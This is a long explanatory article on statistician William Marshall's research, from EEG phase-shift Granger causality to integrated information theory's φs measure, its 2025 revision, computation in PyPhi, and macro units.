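# William Marshall: from statistics to integrated information theory

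## Training, career and present role

William Marshall is a Canadian statistician who works on integrated information theory (IIT), a mathematical theory of consciousness. According to IIT, an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects that a physical system has on itself. Marshall is an associate professor and department chair at Brock University in St. Catharines, Ontario. Since 2014 he has also worked with Giulio Tononi's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, proposed IIT. Marshall wrote nearly all his papers on the theory with co-authors.

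Neuroscientists use statistics to measure how brain regions influence one another, and there is evidence that this influence changes as people lose consciousness. In *Granger Causality Analysis of Steady-State Electroencephalographic Signals during Propofol-Induced Anaesthesia*, Barrett, Murphy and colleagues (2012) developed a statistical method for estimating directed influence between brain signals and applied it to people under a general anaesthetic. They named integrated information as one of the quantities that theorists had begun to link to the level of consciousness. It is a statistician's job to define such quantities, work out how to calculate them and check how they behave on noisy data. Marshall's staff page at Brock University, *William Marshall*, lists computational statistics with applications to neuroscience as his main interest. He describes his work on brain recordings there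 as supplying "empirical counterparts" to his theoretical research on causal structure.

Marshall took his BSc at Brock, then a master's degree in mathematics and a doctorate in statistics at the University of Waterloo. He completed the doctorate in 2014 under Paul Marriott and began working on IIT in Madison the same year. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, April 2018) lists Madison as his only affiliation. He later joined Brock's Department of Mathematics and Statistics as an assistant professor, and held that rank when the university interviewed him about research connected with the 2021 Canada Games. An undated profile from the Wisconsin Institute for Sleep and Consciousness, *William Marshall, PhD*, lists him as an assistant professor at Brock and an assistant researcher in Madison. Brock's more recent page, which includes courses up to winter 2026,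 lists him as associate professor and chair.

His secondary field is sports analytics, and his projects include a statistical model for predicting golfers' performance, as he explained in Brock University's *Dr. William Marshall*. A team he led shared a 2025 research prize for work on artificial consciousness.

### The doctoral thesis

Marshall's thesis concerns electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers usually measured the connection between two EEG signals by their coherence, which is roughly their correlation at a given frequency. Coherence is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which signal leads. It also averages over a second or more of data, which hides brief events. Marshall built a measure from those brief events instead in *Statistical Analysis of EEG Phase Shift Events* (2014).

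The events are phase shifts. An EEG signal filtered to a narrow band, 8 to 10 cycles per second in his main study, looks like a wave, and its phase at any instant is the point it has reached in its cycle. Two signals are in a stable relation while the difference between their phases stays nearly constant. A phase shift is a sudden change in that difference, which happens when one or both waves jump forward or back. Some neuroscientists think that the stable periods occur when groups of neurons work together as a temporary assembly, and that a shift marks the assembly's breakup. Because a shift requires a jump in at least one of the two signals, Marshall searched for jumps in each electrode's signal separately, which gave every electrode its own list of events.

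At first he marked a shift wherever the phase began to change faster than a threshold, which he chose by eye, as earlier researchers had. Other specialists worried that nobody could reproduce such a choice. He therefore restated the task as a change-point problem, which means testing whether and when some property of a series jumped. The estimated phase is the sum of the true phase, a periodic error from the filtering, and random noise. Under the null hypothesis the true phase stays constant, and under the alternative it jumps at an unknown moment.

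He compared two statistics for this test. The cumulative sum adds up the deviations of the phase from its average, so a lasting jump builds into a large total. The phase derivative uses only the slope of the phase at each instant. To find how large a cumulative sum chance alone would produce, he cut the signal into blocks long enough to preserve its short-term patterns, shuffled them and recalculated the statistic many times.

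On simulated pairs of chaotic oscillators, where he could identify the true shifts, the cumulative sum was 82 percent accurate and the derivative 62 percent. On simple noisy oscillators, the derivative was slightly more accurate, at 94 percent against 91. The cumulative sum is better at detecting small jumps, while the derivative is better at separating jumps that come close together. Shifts in EEG can come several times a second, so he used the derivative for the brain recordings.

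The shifts at one electrode form what statisticians call a point process, a random sequence of moments in time. Marshall modelled the rate of shifts at each electrode as a function of recent shifts at all the electrodes:

log λⱼ(t) = γⱼ₀ + Σᵢ Σₘ γᵢₘ Rᵢₘ(t)

Here λⱼ(t) is the rate of shifts at electrode j at time t, given everything that has happened up to then. Rᵢₘ(t) is the number of shifts at electrode i during the m-th window before t, each window lasting 100 milliseconds. γⱼ₀ sets a base rate, and γᵢₘ expresses how much a shift at i in that window raises or lowers the rate at j. The first sum runs over all the electrodes in the analysis, including j. The second runs over three to five windows, so the model covers the 300 to 500 milliseconds before t. Marshall chose the number of windows with a standard criterion that penalises needless parameters.

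Marshall inferred the direction of a connection using Granger causality, an idea that the economist Clive Granger published in 1969. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves the prediction of the other's future, once the model has taken everything else into account. To test for a connection from i to j, Marshall fitted the equation for j with and without the history of i, and calculated −2 log(L*/L), where L is the likelihood of the data under the full model and L* the likelihood under the reduced one. If i has no influence on j, this number approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are windows, so an unusually large value is evidence of a connection. The connection from j to i is tested separately, and the result may differ. Marshall named the measure phase shift Granger causality. An unrecorded source that drives both signals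 can produce the same result, and he notes that one can infer a true causal relation only after accounting for every possible confounder.

He tried the method on recordings that Brock's Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience Lab had made of 18 participants aged 12 to 14. The participants rested for four minutes while looking at a cross. In a visual task they pressed buttons to tell two stimuli apart, and in an auditory task they listened for a rare tone in one ear while ignoring the other ear. Marshall used eight electrodes on each side of the head and tested all 56 directed connections within each hemisphere. He ran the analysis first with the threshold he had picked by eye and later with an objective one adapted from his work on change points.

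| | Rest | Auditory task | Visual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of connections, threshold by eye | 5.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Mean number of connections, objective threshold | 6.1 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Clustering, threshold by eye | 0.095 | 0.216 | 0.198 |
| Clustering, objective threshold | 0.114 | 0.243 | 0.196 |

The connection counts are averages per participant, for one hemisphere and one distance class (short or long). Clustering is how much an electrode's neighbours in the network also connect with each other. The differences between rest and the tasks were statistically significant with both thresholds.

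Marshall stressed that during the tasks there were more long connections, mostly between the front and the back of the head, and fewer short ones between neighbouring electrodes. This was true of both hemispheres in every participant. The thesis prints the same test value for the effect in both analyses (F = 145.5), although the underlying counts differ, so at least one of them is probably a mistake. The consistency across participants is better evidence for the effect than the test value.

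The totals also call for caution because the recordings differed in length. Each task took about 15 minutes, against four minutes of rest, and a longer recording gives the test more power to detect a connection. Marshall describes no step to equalise the lengths. The extra power could explain why the tasks yielded more connections overall, but not why they yielded fewer short connections. The direction of the connections was not very regular either. A separate test for asymmetries shared across the group found two with the first threshold and one with the second, and Marshall suggests that directions may vary from person to person.

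A more basic difficulty is that electrical activity spreads through the head, so a single source reaches many electrodes at once and may look like a connection between two places. Marshall studied this by simulation. He placed two artificial sources in a model head, one near the front and one at the back, and let each shift in the front source raise the chance of a shift in the back one for the next half second. He then mixed their signals across the scalp with ten sources of unrelated activity and some measurement noise, and checked whether his method could recover the connection.

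With the signal at −4.8 decibels relative to the unrelated activity, the objective threshold recovered the connection in all 18 simulated recordings and the threshold chosen by eye in 16. The full change-point procedure, which has a stricter criterion for a shift, recovered it in only 3. False connections were rare up to about −2.7 decibels and spread across the scalp above that level. Unrelated activity therefore helps the method, because the phase at an electrode mostly follows the strongest source there, and a distant source rarely dominates amid plenty of other nearby activity.

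Marshall argued that real EEG is well below this limit. He inferred from other researchers' work that a typical source contributes about 4.5 percent of the recorded activity, while in his simulations the trouble began at 17.5 percent per source. He conceded that nobody can confirm this for a particular recording. He thought the short connections at rest might partly reflect electrical spread, but the long ones during the tasks would not appear without some real coupling between front and back. In the last part of the thesis, he tried to avoid the problem by first estimating the sources inside the brain and then searching for phase shifts there.

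### Madison: sleep research and collaborators

Tononi's group studies both sleep and consciousness, and Marshall has co-authored papers on both. Tononi and the neuroscientist Chiara Cirelli have long argued that synapses, the contacts between neurons, grow stronger on balance while an animal is awake and learning, and that sleep weakens them again. Luisa de Vivo, Michele Bellesi, Marshall and four colleagues tested this in *Ultrastructural evidence for synaptic scaling across the wake/sleep cycle* (*Science*, 2017). They used three-dimensional electron microscopy to measure 6,920 synapses in the motor and sensory cortex of mice. The area of contact between the two neurons was about 18 percent smaller after sleep than after waking. Synapses shrank in proportion to their size, though the largest mostly did not shrink. Electron microscopy requires preserved tissue, so the study compared different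 animals rather than the same synapses before and after sleep.

A 2021 paper in *Nature Communications* came closer to that second comparison. Daisuke Miyamoto, Marshall, Tononi and Cirelli followed hundreds of dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which many synapses sit, in living adult mice that were learning a movement task. They used the amount of one type of receptor on the surface of the spines as a marker of synaptic strength. This amount fell on balance during sleep, both before and after the learning. The spines that learning had strengthened most were stronger relative to the others after sleep than after sleep deprivation, because sleep weakened the others.

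Three co-authors recur on Marshall's papers about consciousness. Larissa Albantakis, a researcher in the psychiatry department at Madison, is first author on the 2023 paper that sets out the current version of IIT. William Mayner is first author on the 2018 paper on PyPhi, the software the group uses to calculate integrated information. Graham Findlay is first author on *Dissociating artificial intelligence from artificial consciousness* (2024), which applies the theory to computers.

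### Integrated information theory in outline

IIT starts from experience and works towards the physical world. According to its proponents, every experience exists and has five further properties. It is intrinsic, existing for itself and not for an outside observer. It is specific, being this experience and no other. It is unitary, so nobody experiences the left and right halves of a scene separately. It is definite, with certain contents and no more. It is structured, as when someone sees a book lying to the left of a cup. The claim that all experiences have these properties is a premise drawn from introspection, and a critic may reject it.

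The next step is to translate the properties into cause-effect power, the capacity of a system in its current state to affect and be affected. The system must have this power over itself, and the power must be specific, unified, defined over a definite set of parts, and internally structured.

To check this, researchers model the system as a set of units, each usually either on or off. A transition probability matrix (TPM) gives the probability of each next state from every state the system could be set to. One example in *Intrinsic units* has eight units and therefore 256 possible states, each with its own row of probabilities. Unlike Granger causality, which relies on recorded signals, a TPM also covers states that the system may never enter on its own.

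System integrated information (φs), calculated from the TPM, measures how far a system specifies its own cause and effect as a whole, beyond what its parts do when separated. A complex is a set of units with more φs than any set that overlaps it, and according to IIT it is the physical basis of one consciousness. The subsets of a complex also specify causes and effects. These causes and effects, together with the overlaps among them, make up the cause-effect structure, which according to IIT accounts for what an experience is like. The sum of the integrated information in that structure is Φ (capital phi), the theory's measure of the quantity of consciousness.

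## How his papers measure integrated information

Marshall and his co-authors measure a system's integration by comparing the probabilities in its transition probability matrix (TPM) with those that result when noise replaces some of its connections. Their measure, φs, developed over several papers. A 2020 paper provided the formula for comparing two sets of probabilities, a later paper added the procedure for cutting a system apart, and a 2025 paper added the requirement that a system must not be fully predictable.

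Researchers obtain a TPM by intervention, setting the system to each possible state in turn and recording how often each next state follows. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, 2026), by a chemical engineer outside the group, gives a small example. Two units, A and B, each copy the other's last state with a reliability of, say, 0.75. Each row below gives the probabilities of the next state.

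| Current state (A, B) | off, off | off, on | on, off | on, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| off, on | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| on, off | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| on, on | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |

### Intrinsic difference

To compare two sets of probabilities, p and q, over the same states, the group uses the intrinsic difference:

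ID(p, q) = max over all states s of p(s) · log(p(s) / q(s))

The first factor is how likely a state is under p. The logarithm measures how much more likely that state is under p than under q. The formula keeps only the state with the largest product. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in ibits, short for intrinsic bits.

Leonardo Barbosa, Marshall and three co-authors introduced the formula in *Scientific Reports* in 2020. Earlier versions of IIT had borrowed general-purpose measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up the same product over all states. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, Tegmark (2016) counted hundreds of possible measures, only a handful of which had a minimum of attractive properties. Having so many options is a difficulty for a theory that identifies consciousness with what is being measured, because how conscious someone is cannot depend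 on which formula a researcher chooses.

Barbosa and his co-authors proved that only the intrinsic difference meets three requirements. Causality means a state counts only if it is more likely than chance. Specificity means the information belongs to one particular state, which is why the formula takes a maximum rather than an average. Intrinsicality rules out splitting the state into signal and noise, which an outside observer could do.

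The third requirement has a large effect on noisy systems. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four fully reliable units, each with a different function, which specify their next state with 4 ibits, one per unit. If one unit becomes noisy and enters its expected state with probability 0.6, the total falls to 1.95. Taken one at a time, the three reliable units would still contribute 3 ibits and the noisy one about 0.16. The total is lower than that sum because the measure multiplies the whole system's information by the probability of its complete next state, which is now 0.6.

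### From the TPM to φs

The same paper, published in *Entropy* in 2023, sets out the rest of the procedure. Researchers first find the effect state, which is the next state that the system's current state specifies most strongly. For each possible next state, they divide its probability given the current state by its average probability across all the states they could have put the system in. They then multiply the logarithm of that ratio by the state's probability given the current state. The effect state is the one with the highest product. They find the cause state in a similar way, using Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each past state is given the current one.

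Suppose both units in Tanabe's pair are on. The next state "on, on" has probability 0.5625, compared with a column average of 0.25, so its product is 0.5625 · log₂(2.25), or 0.658. The other three states are less likely than average, so their products are negative. "On, on" is therefore the effect state and, by symmetry, also the cause state.

The researchers then cut the system. A cut divides it into two or more parts and, for each part, replaces the incoming connections, the outgoing ones or both with noise. If p is the probability of the effect state in the intact system and r its probability after the cut, then

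φe = p · log(p / r)

A matching formula gives φc for the cause state. For each cut, the theory takes the smaller of the cause and effect values, on the principle that nothing exists more than the least it exists.

Cuts that remove many connections tend to do more damage than cuts that remove few. To compare them fairly, Marshall and colleagues divide each value by the number of connections the cut could remove, which they prove is the highest value it could reach. The cut with the lowest ratio is the weakest link, and φs is the undivided value for that cut. (The group's 2025 paper and its published version both print "argmax" in this formula, although the text correctly calls for a minimum.)

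The pair can be cut in three ways. Removing either connection lowers the probability of "on, on" to 0.375 and gives a value of 0.329. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.25 and gives 0.658, or 0.329 per connection. The three cuts therefore tie per connection, and the rule for ties selects the cut with the largest value before dividing by the number of connections, so φs is 0.658. The uniqueness proof covers the intrinsic difference but not this rule, which doubles the result here.

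If each unit copied itself instead of its partner, the probabilities from "on, on" would be the same. But no connections would run between the units, so a cut would change nothing and φs would be 0. φs therefore depends on how a system is wired as well as on what it will do next.

To find the complexes, researchers calculate φs for every subset of units, set aside the subset with the highest value and repeat the search among the rest. Two overlapping sets that tie for the maximum exclude each other. The 2023 paper on IIT 4.0, which Marshall co-wrote with at least ten others, adopted this procedure. In the previous version, researchers used Φ to identify the complex, so they had to work out a full cause-effect structure for every candidate. In IIT 4.0, they work out the structure only for the complex they have found using φs.

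### The 2025 revision

Under the 2023 definition, a fully predictable system could score very high. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi came to regard this as a mistake. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025), they consider a single unit that always keeps its state. An experimenter can switch it on and off and see that its present state determines its next one. But when left alone in the on state, the unit can only stay on, so they conclude that it cannot make a difference to itself.

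They therefore require a system to leave other states possible, and call the degree to which it does so intrinsic differentiation. It is the intrinsic difference between a distribution with all its probability on the specified state and the system's actual distribution. The first gives that state a probability of 1 and the second a probability of p, so the result is 1 · log(1/p), or −log p. The older quantity, renamed intrinsic specification, expresses how strongly the system favours that state. The smallest of the relevant values again decides:

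φs = min{φc, φe, ii}

Here ii is the smaller of differentiation and specification, taken over both cause and effect.

A single unit has no parts to separate, so its φs equals its ii. For a unit that keeps its state with probability p > ½, this is min{p · log₂(2p), −log₂ p}. The earlier measure used only the first term.

| p | Earlier measure, p · log₂(2p) | Differentiation, −log₂ p | Revised φs |
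|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.158 | 0.737 | 0.158 |
| 0.744 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| 0.9 | 0.763 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| 0.99 | 0.976 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Before the revision, a perfectly reliable unit had the maximum value, 1 ibit. It now has 0 ibits, and the maximum is at p = 0.744.

The best balance is different in larger systems. Mayner and colleagues consider n units that enter one particular state with probability p and are equally likely to enter any of the others. For six units, their formulas give the highest intrinsic information, about 1.54 ibits, when p is about 0.34. At that value, the particular state is still much more probable than any one of the 63 others.

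They also re-examined a six-unit network from the IIT 4.0 paper, in which a parameter K sets how deterministic the units are. The network forms one complex when K is above about 0.775 and breaks into pairs below that. The new requirement affects φs only when K is above about 2.8, so it does not cause the breakup.

Tanabe's results for rings, in which each unit copies the one before it, are less generous. If every unit's reliability is η and all n units are on, then

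φs = min{2ηⁿ · log₂(2η), −n · log₂ η}

The first term, which is the value under the earlier measure, reaches 2 ibits in a perfectly reliable ring of any size. Tanabe proves that φs stays below 1 when the second term is included. Its maximum is 0.747 for two units, at a reliability of 0.772, and 0.943 for ten units, at a reliability of 0.937.

The argument for the revision is conceptual, and no experiment prompted it. A critic may also object that specification still depends on averaging over states that an experimenter imposes. If those states help show what a system can do to itself, it is not obvious why they cannot also count as the alternatives that the predictable unit is supposed to lack.

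In the version of *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* that *Entropy* published in April 2026, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi add that differentiation is not the same as randomness at the finest grain. A large unit can have alternatives because many arrangements of its parts count as the same overall state. They also distinguish differentiation from entropy, which is an average over all states, whereas −log p concerns a single state.

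The group has begun to use the revision. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, a November 2025 research proposal by Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, includes it in the definition of φs. Tanabe ran his checks on a development version of PyPhi that offers a 2026 formalism with the new requirement. The front page of the PyPhi documentation still lists the 2023 paper as the latest formalism.

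### Exact calculation and its substitutes

PyPhi is a free Python package. The user supplies a transition probability matrix (TPM) and a current state, and the program finds the main complex, its cause-effect structure and its Φ. *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) described the package when IIT 3.0 was the current version of the theory. In the worst case, the running time for n units grew in proportion to n · 53ⁿ, because the numbers of states, subsets and cuts all grow exponentially. On 32 processor cores, a ring of three units took about a second, five units took 16 seconds and seven units took 2.75 hours. The practical limit was 10 to 12 units.

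φs needs fewer steps than the old Φ, but the number of cuts still grows explosively. Tanabe counted 3 distinct cuts for two units, 1,061 for five and 510,313 for eight, and a full search must repeat the work for every subset of units. The TPM is a separate obstacle. A brain would have to be set to every one of its possible states, which no experimenter can do. For a computer, researchers can derive the table from the design.

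PyPhi offers two shortcuts for calculating Φ. "Cut one" tests only cuts that separate a single unit from the rest. "No new concepts" assumes that a cut never creates new causes and effects. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (Nilsen, Juel and Marshall, 2019) compared these and other substitutes with exact values of IIT 3.0's Φ in 2,032 random networks of three to six units.

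Both shortcuts correlated almost perfectly with the exact values (r above 0.996). But they still needed the full transition probability matrix, and the computation they required still grew exponentially, so they could handle systems only a few units larger.

Measures that are easier to compute tracked Φ less closely. Most of them describe a network as a whole and not its current state, so Nilsen and his co-authors compared them with each network's highest Φ across all states. The rank correlation with that peak was 0.83 for the number of states a network could reach, 0.82 for Φ*, a measure that researchers can apply to recorded signals, and 0.72 for the compressibility of the signals. Many networks had a peak of exactly 0 or 1, and without them the three correlations fell to 0.70, 0.70 and 0.62. Low scores usually meant a low Φ, so such measures can help to rule integration out, but high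 scores did not reliably mean a high Φ.

The comparison does not apply to the revised theory, because all 2,032 networks were deterministic and each would now have a φs of 0 at the level of its individual units. Validating substitutes for the revised measure requires noisy networks.

Marshall's statistical training is most visible in the 2025 proposal. Nobody had systematically worked out how large the error from earlier shortcuts might be, and Marshall and colleagues plan to do so. They would search only the most likely states and use the structure of the network to choose promising cuts. They also propose to sample states and cuts at random, which would let them calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for φs and formally test the hypothesis that φs = 0. Finally, they would compare the estimates with exact values in small networks of increasing complexity and extrapolate the error to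 networks too large for exact calculation.

The document is a proposal and contains no estimates. The statistics will be difficult because φs depends on the single weakest cut, which a random sample can easily miss. Missing it tends to make the system look more integrated than it is. Since φs cannot be negative, the hypothesis φs = 0 lies at the edge of its range, where standard tests are often unreliable. The extrapolation will work only if errors in large networks follow the same pattern as errors in small ones.

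### Objections from intractability and redefinition

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), who are otherwise sympathetic to the theory, argue in *Integrated information theory* that Φ is undefined for brains, so a faster algorithm would not be enough. The calculation assumes that the present state alone fixes the probabilities of the next one, but in the usual models of brain activity, those probabilities also depend on earlier states. The calculation could include the whole past and treat all histories as equally likely, but for some processes, such as a random walk, the result does not converge as the history grows longer. No one has computed Φ for a realistic model of a physical system.

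Barrett and his co-authors therefore argue that experimenters have proxies for Φ, much as gross domestic product is a proxy for living standards, rather than approximations, which require a well-defined target and a limit on the error. The most successful proxy, the perturbational complexity index, measures how varied the brain's electrical response is to a magnetic pulse. It reliably separates waking from deep sleep and anaesthesia, but they consider the results equally compatible with weaker versions of IIT and arguably with rival theories.

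Marshall's group had already accepted part of this. The 2018 PyPhi paper warns that the analysis is meaningful only for systems without memory and that tables derived from EEG recordings may not qualify. The 2025 proposal concedes that existing proxies cannot reliably test the theory. Its planned error bounds would supply one of the two things that Barrett and colleagues find missing, but not the other, a definition that works for systems with memory. The group's models partly address this by starting from a finest grain without memory and deriving the probabilities of larger units from it. It is an open question whether nature has such a grain. Barrett and his co-authors point out that the best theories in physics describe continuous fields, and suggest rebuilding the calculation so that it uses only the present state.

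Barrett and his co-authors do not object to the repeated changes in the formula, but the changes mean that evidence for one version is not automatically evidence for the next. IIT has had four numbered versions since 2004, and now a revision of the fourth. When Nilsen and his co-authors compared the Φ of version 2.0 with that of version 3.0 state by state, they found a rank correlation of only 0.62.

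Mayner and colleagues describe the changes as attempts to match the mathematics more closely to the properties of experience. This is a fair answer to the charge that they are rescuing the theory from failed predictions, since no failed prediction led to the latest change. But it also means that there is no observational evidence for a peak at p = 0.744 rather than at p = 1.

Researchers can test some of the theory's claims without the formula. According to IIT, silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they could fire, so disabling neurons that are already silent should change what a person experiences. A research consortium called INTREPID is testing this prediction.

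## Which level of detail counts: from single units to larger parts

To calculate φs, one must first choose the units. A brain's units could be molecules, neurons or regions, and a computer's could be transistors, logic gates or processors. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) list candidates for the brain that range from whole regions down to quarks, with time steps from minutes to microseconds. Each choice gives a different TPM, and possibly a different φs.

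In IIT, the right grain is the one that gives the system the most φs, and all other grains are excluded. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues explain why in *Only what exists can cause* (2022). Suppose the units of a conscious brain are minicolumns, groups of roughly 100 to 1,000 neurons. If single neurons and larger regions also counted as units, the same cause-effect power would be counted several times.

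Marshall and his co-authors have argued since 2016 that this rule need not select the finest grain. Many scientists and philosophers assume that it always would, because the smallest parts determine everything the larger ones do. If it always did, the rule would be trivial.

### Averaging and black-boxing

Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi's, wrote the 2016 paper *Can the macro beat the micro?* with Albantakis, Marshall and Tononi. They simulated small networks of logic gates and found that Φ was sometimes higher when they grouped the gates into larger units. Marshall and colleagues summarised the reason in 2018. In a noisy network, one state can lead to several next states, and several past states can lead to the same present one. Grouping can reduce both kinds of ambiguity, so a state of the larger units specifies its cause and effect more precisely. The grouping adds no new forces,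 since the TPM of the larger units follows entirely from that of the smaller ones.

The 2016 paper grouped units by averaging, also known as coarse-graining, in which the state of a macro unit depends only on how many of its members are on. *Intrinsic units* gives an example with four micro units, A, B, C and D. When all of them are off, A has a 0.05 probability of being on at the next step. This rises by 0.01 if A is on, by 0.1 if its partner B is on, and by 0.8 if C and D are both on. The other three units follow the same pattern, so each pair responds mainly to the other pair. With all four units off, the best systems of micro units are the two pairs, each with a φs of 0.044. If each pair instead counts as one macro unit, which is on only when both members are on, the two macro units roughly copy each other and their φs is 1.004.

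Averaging works when the members of a group are alike, but a neuron's parts do different jobs. Synapses receive signals, the cell body combines them, and the axon hillock sends the result onwards. An average would hide these differences, so Marshall and colleagues introduced black-boxing, which defines the state of a group as the state of its output unit at a chosen time step, whatever the hidden units are doing. In a neuron, the output unit is the axon hillock.

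For two units, "on, off" and "off, on" have the same average, so averaging must map both to the same macro state. If the units instead form a black box with the second unit as its output, the macro state is on for "off, on" and off for "on, off". The hidden units must still contribute causally to the output, and two black boxes may not share a unit.

The 2018 paper attributes the gain from black-boxing mainly to greater integration, whereas averaging helps mainly by reducing ambiguity. Black boxes can share more inputs and outputs than the micro units inside them, which makes the system more integrated.

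*Intrinsic units* applies the newer measure to a black-boxing example with eight units in two mirror-image halves. In the left half, A and B roughly copy G, a unit in the right half. C tends to switch on if A or B is on. D is more likely to switch on the more of A, B and C are on, and it weakly influences A and B in return. The right half works the same way and takes its input from C. With all eight units on, the highest φs among systems of micro units is 0.135. When each half is treated as a black box whose state depends on its output unit, C or G, over two time steps, φs is 1.118.

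The authors tested only one way of assigning states to these black boxes, since there can be far too many to test them all. A group of k units observed over τ steps has 2^(2^(kτ)) − 2 possible assignments, which is 14 for two units and one step but about 10⁷⁷ for four units and two steps. Other assignments might give a higher value, so 1.118 is a lower bound on what the macro level can reach.

### What may count as a unit

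With so much freedom in grouping, someone could join unrelated parts into a "unit" just because the resulting system scores well. *Intrinsic units*, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in the journal *Neuroscience of Consciousness* on 15 April 2026, sets a condition to prevent this. The parts of a macro unit, taken as a system, must have a φs above zero and higher than that of any other system one could build from those parts. The paper calls such a unit "maximally irreducible within".

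They illustrate the condition with four units arranged in a square, each strongly influenced by its horizontal neighbour, and ask whether the vertical pairs can serve as macro units. With no vertical connections, each unit has a φs of 0.024 and each vertical pair has 0, so the pairs do not qualify. A very weak vertical connection, which increases the neighbour's probability of being on by 0.01, raises the pair's φs to 0.005. The pair still does not qualify, because a single unit alone has a higher φs. When the connection increases the probability by 0.25, the pair qualifies.

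Macro units, like micro units, must have exactly two states. With more states, a macro unit would retain distinctions from its parts, and its score would include cause-effect power that belongs to the finer grain.

### The two-unit example

A system of two micro units, A and B, is the smallest in which a macro unit has higher integrated information than the micro units that make it up. Each micro unit works roughly like a noisy AND gate, which is likely to be on only if both units were on.

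| Current state (A, B) | Probability that A is on next | Probability that B is on next | Probability that both are on next |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| on, off | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.0030 |
| off, on | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.0030 |
| on, on | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |

Suppose both units are off. While B is off, A's own state makes no difference to what A does next, so A has a φs of 0 by itself, and so does B. The pair has a φs of 0.005 because each unit slightly affects the other, so it narrowly passes the test for a macro unit.

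Now treat the pair as one unit that is on when both A and B are on, and off otherwise. To find how it behaves when off, average the first three rows of the table: it stays off with a probability of 0.9972. When on, it stays on with a probability of 0.9025. The macro unit's state thus makes a large difference to its next state. For a single unit, φs is simply its intrinsic information, and the cause side gives the smaller value:

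φs = 0.9109 · log₂(0.9972 / 0.5473) = 0.788

Here 0.9109 is the probability that the unit was off before, given that it is off now, and 0.5473 is the probability that it will be off next, averaged over its two states.

Much of the increase from 0.005 to 0.788 comes from grouping A and B into a single unit. The pair scores low because cutting the connections between A and B changes little when both are off. Once the two count as one unit, those connections can no longer be cut. The condition on macro units takes those connections into account, but it only requires the pair to score higher than its members, and here the members score zero.

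The result also depends on a version of φs that the group has since revised. Mayner and colleagues repeated the calculation with the requirement that a system must leave other states possible. They replaced 0.05 with a variable p, 0.06 with p + 0.01 and 0.95 with 1 − p. The macro unit now wins only for p above 0.096, so at the original value of 0.05 the pair of micro units wins. A macro unit that stays off with a probability of 0.9972 has almost no alternative, and its differentiation, −log₂ 0.9972, is only 0.004. (The published formulas seem to put the crossover lower, near p = 0.057, but the macro unit loses at 0.05 either way.)

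The same formula reverses the result of the averaging example with four units. When both macro units are off, they stay off with a probability of about 0.986, which limits their φs to 0.020, while each pair of micro units still has a φs of 0.044. Mayner and colleagues conclude that macro units can still have a higher φs than micro units, but that this depends on how deterministic the system is. Their paper came out eleven days before the journal version of *Intrinsic units*, which still uses the earlier measure and leaves differentiation to "forthcoming work".

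### Does the rule follow from the theory?

*Intrinsic units* extends IIT's requirements for a conscious system to the units that make it up. If a group's parts do not interact, only an outside observer could regard the group as one thing. A conscious system made of such groups would be built "out of nothing", and one made of groups whose parts barely interact would be built out of nearly nothing.

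The extension is reasonable, but it does not have to follow from the premises, because they describe experience and a unit inside a conscious system need not have an experience of its own. The authors accept that units and complexes meet different requirements. A complex must have more φs than any system that overlaps it, including larger ones, while a unit only needs more than anything inside it. They argue that the quantity to maximise is the φs of the whole complex, so a unit's borders should be the ones that give the complex the highest φs.

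The theory's history also suggests that the condition on units was a choice. The 2018 framework started from much the same principles but had no such condition. It guarded against arbitrary grouping by testing cuts between micro units, even when these ran through the middle of a black box. Marshall and his colleagues later rejected this as inconsistent, because a system that exists for itself as a set of macro units should not be cut along lines that do not exist at that level. This is a good reason to prefer the new rule, but the same people derived both rules from similar premises, and the two cannot both have followed from them.

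Another choice is how to weight the states. In the AND example, three of the four micro states count as off and one counts as on, yet the calculation gives off and on equal weight. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objected to this step in Hoel's related work on causation at larger scales. He thinks the probabilities of the macro states should follow from those of the micro states. With off weighted at three quarters, the macro unit's φs under the earlier measure would fall from 0.788 to about 0.36. This would still be higher than the pair's φs, but by a smaller margin.

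The choice of grain affects what a brain can experience. If the units are minicolumns, *Intrinsic units* suggests a time step of around 30 milliseconds, close to the interval below which people perceive separate stimuli as simultaneous. A change in the timing or rate of a neuron's firing would then affect experience only if it switched a minicolumn from one of its two states to the other, though other changes might still affect the rest of the brain. An experimenter could in principle look for exceptions, but would first have to know the right units and states. The authors concede that for a real brain their framework can at most help identify likely candidates.

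### Causal analysis outside consciousness research

Researchers can use the same tools on a system without claiming that it is conscious. Marshall, Kim and colleagues applied them to biology in *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (2017). The 2018 black-boxing paper also applies them to a network model of the cycle by which a fission yeast cell grows and divides, in which each component is either on or off. Marshall and colleagues calculated Φ at different grains and found local peaks that remained stable as the simulated cycle ran. A wiring diagram shows which components act on which, but not which groups act jointly or at what scale. Several such peaks may be useful to a biologist at once, whereas in IIT only the highest matters for consciousness.

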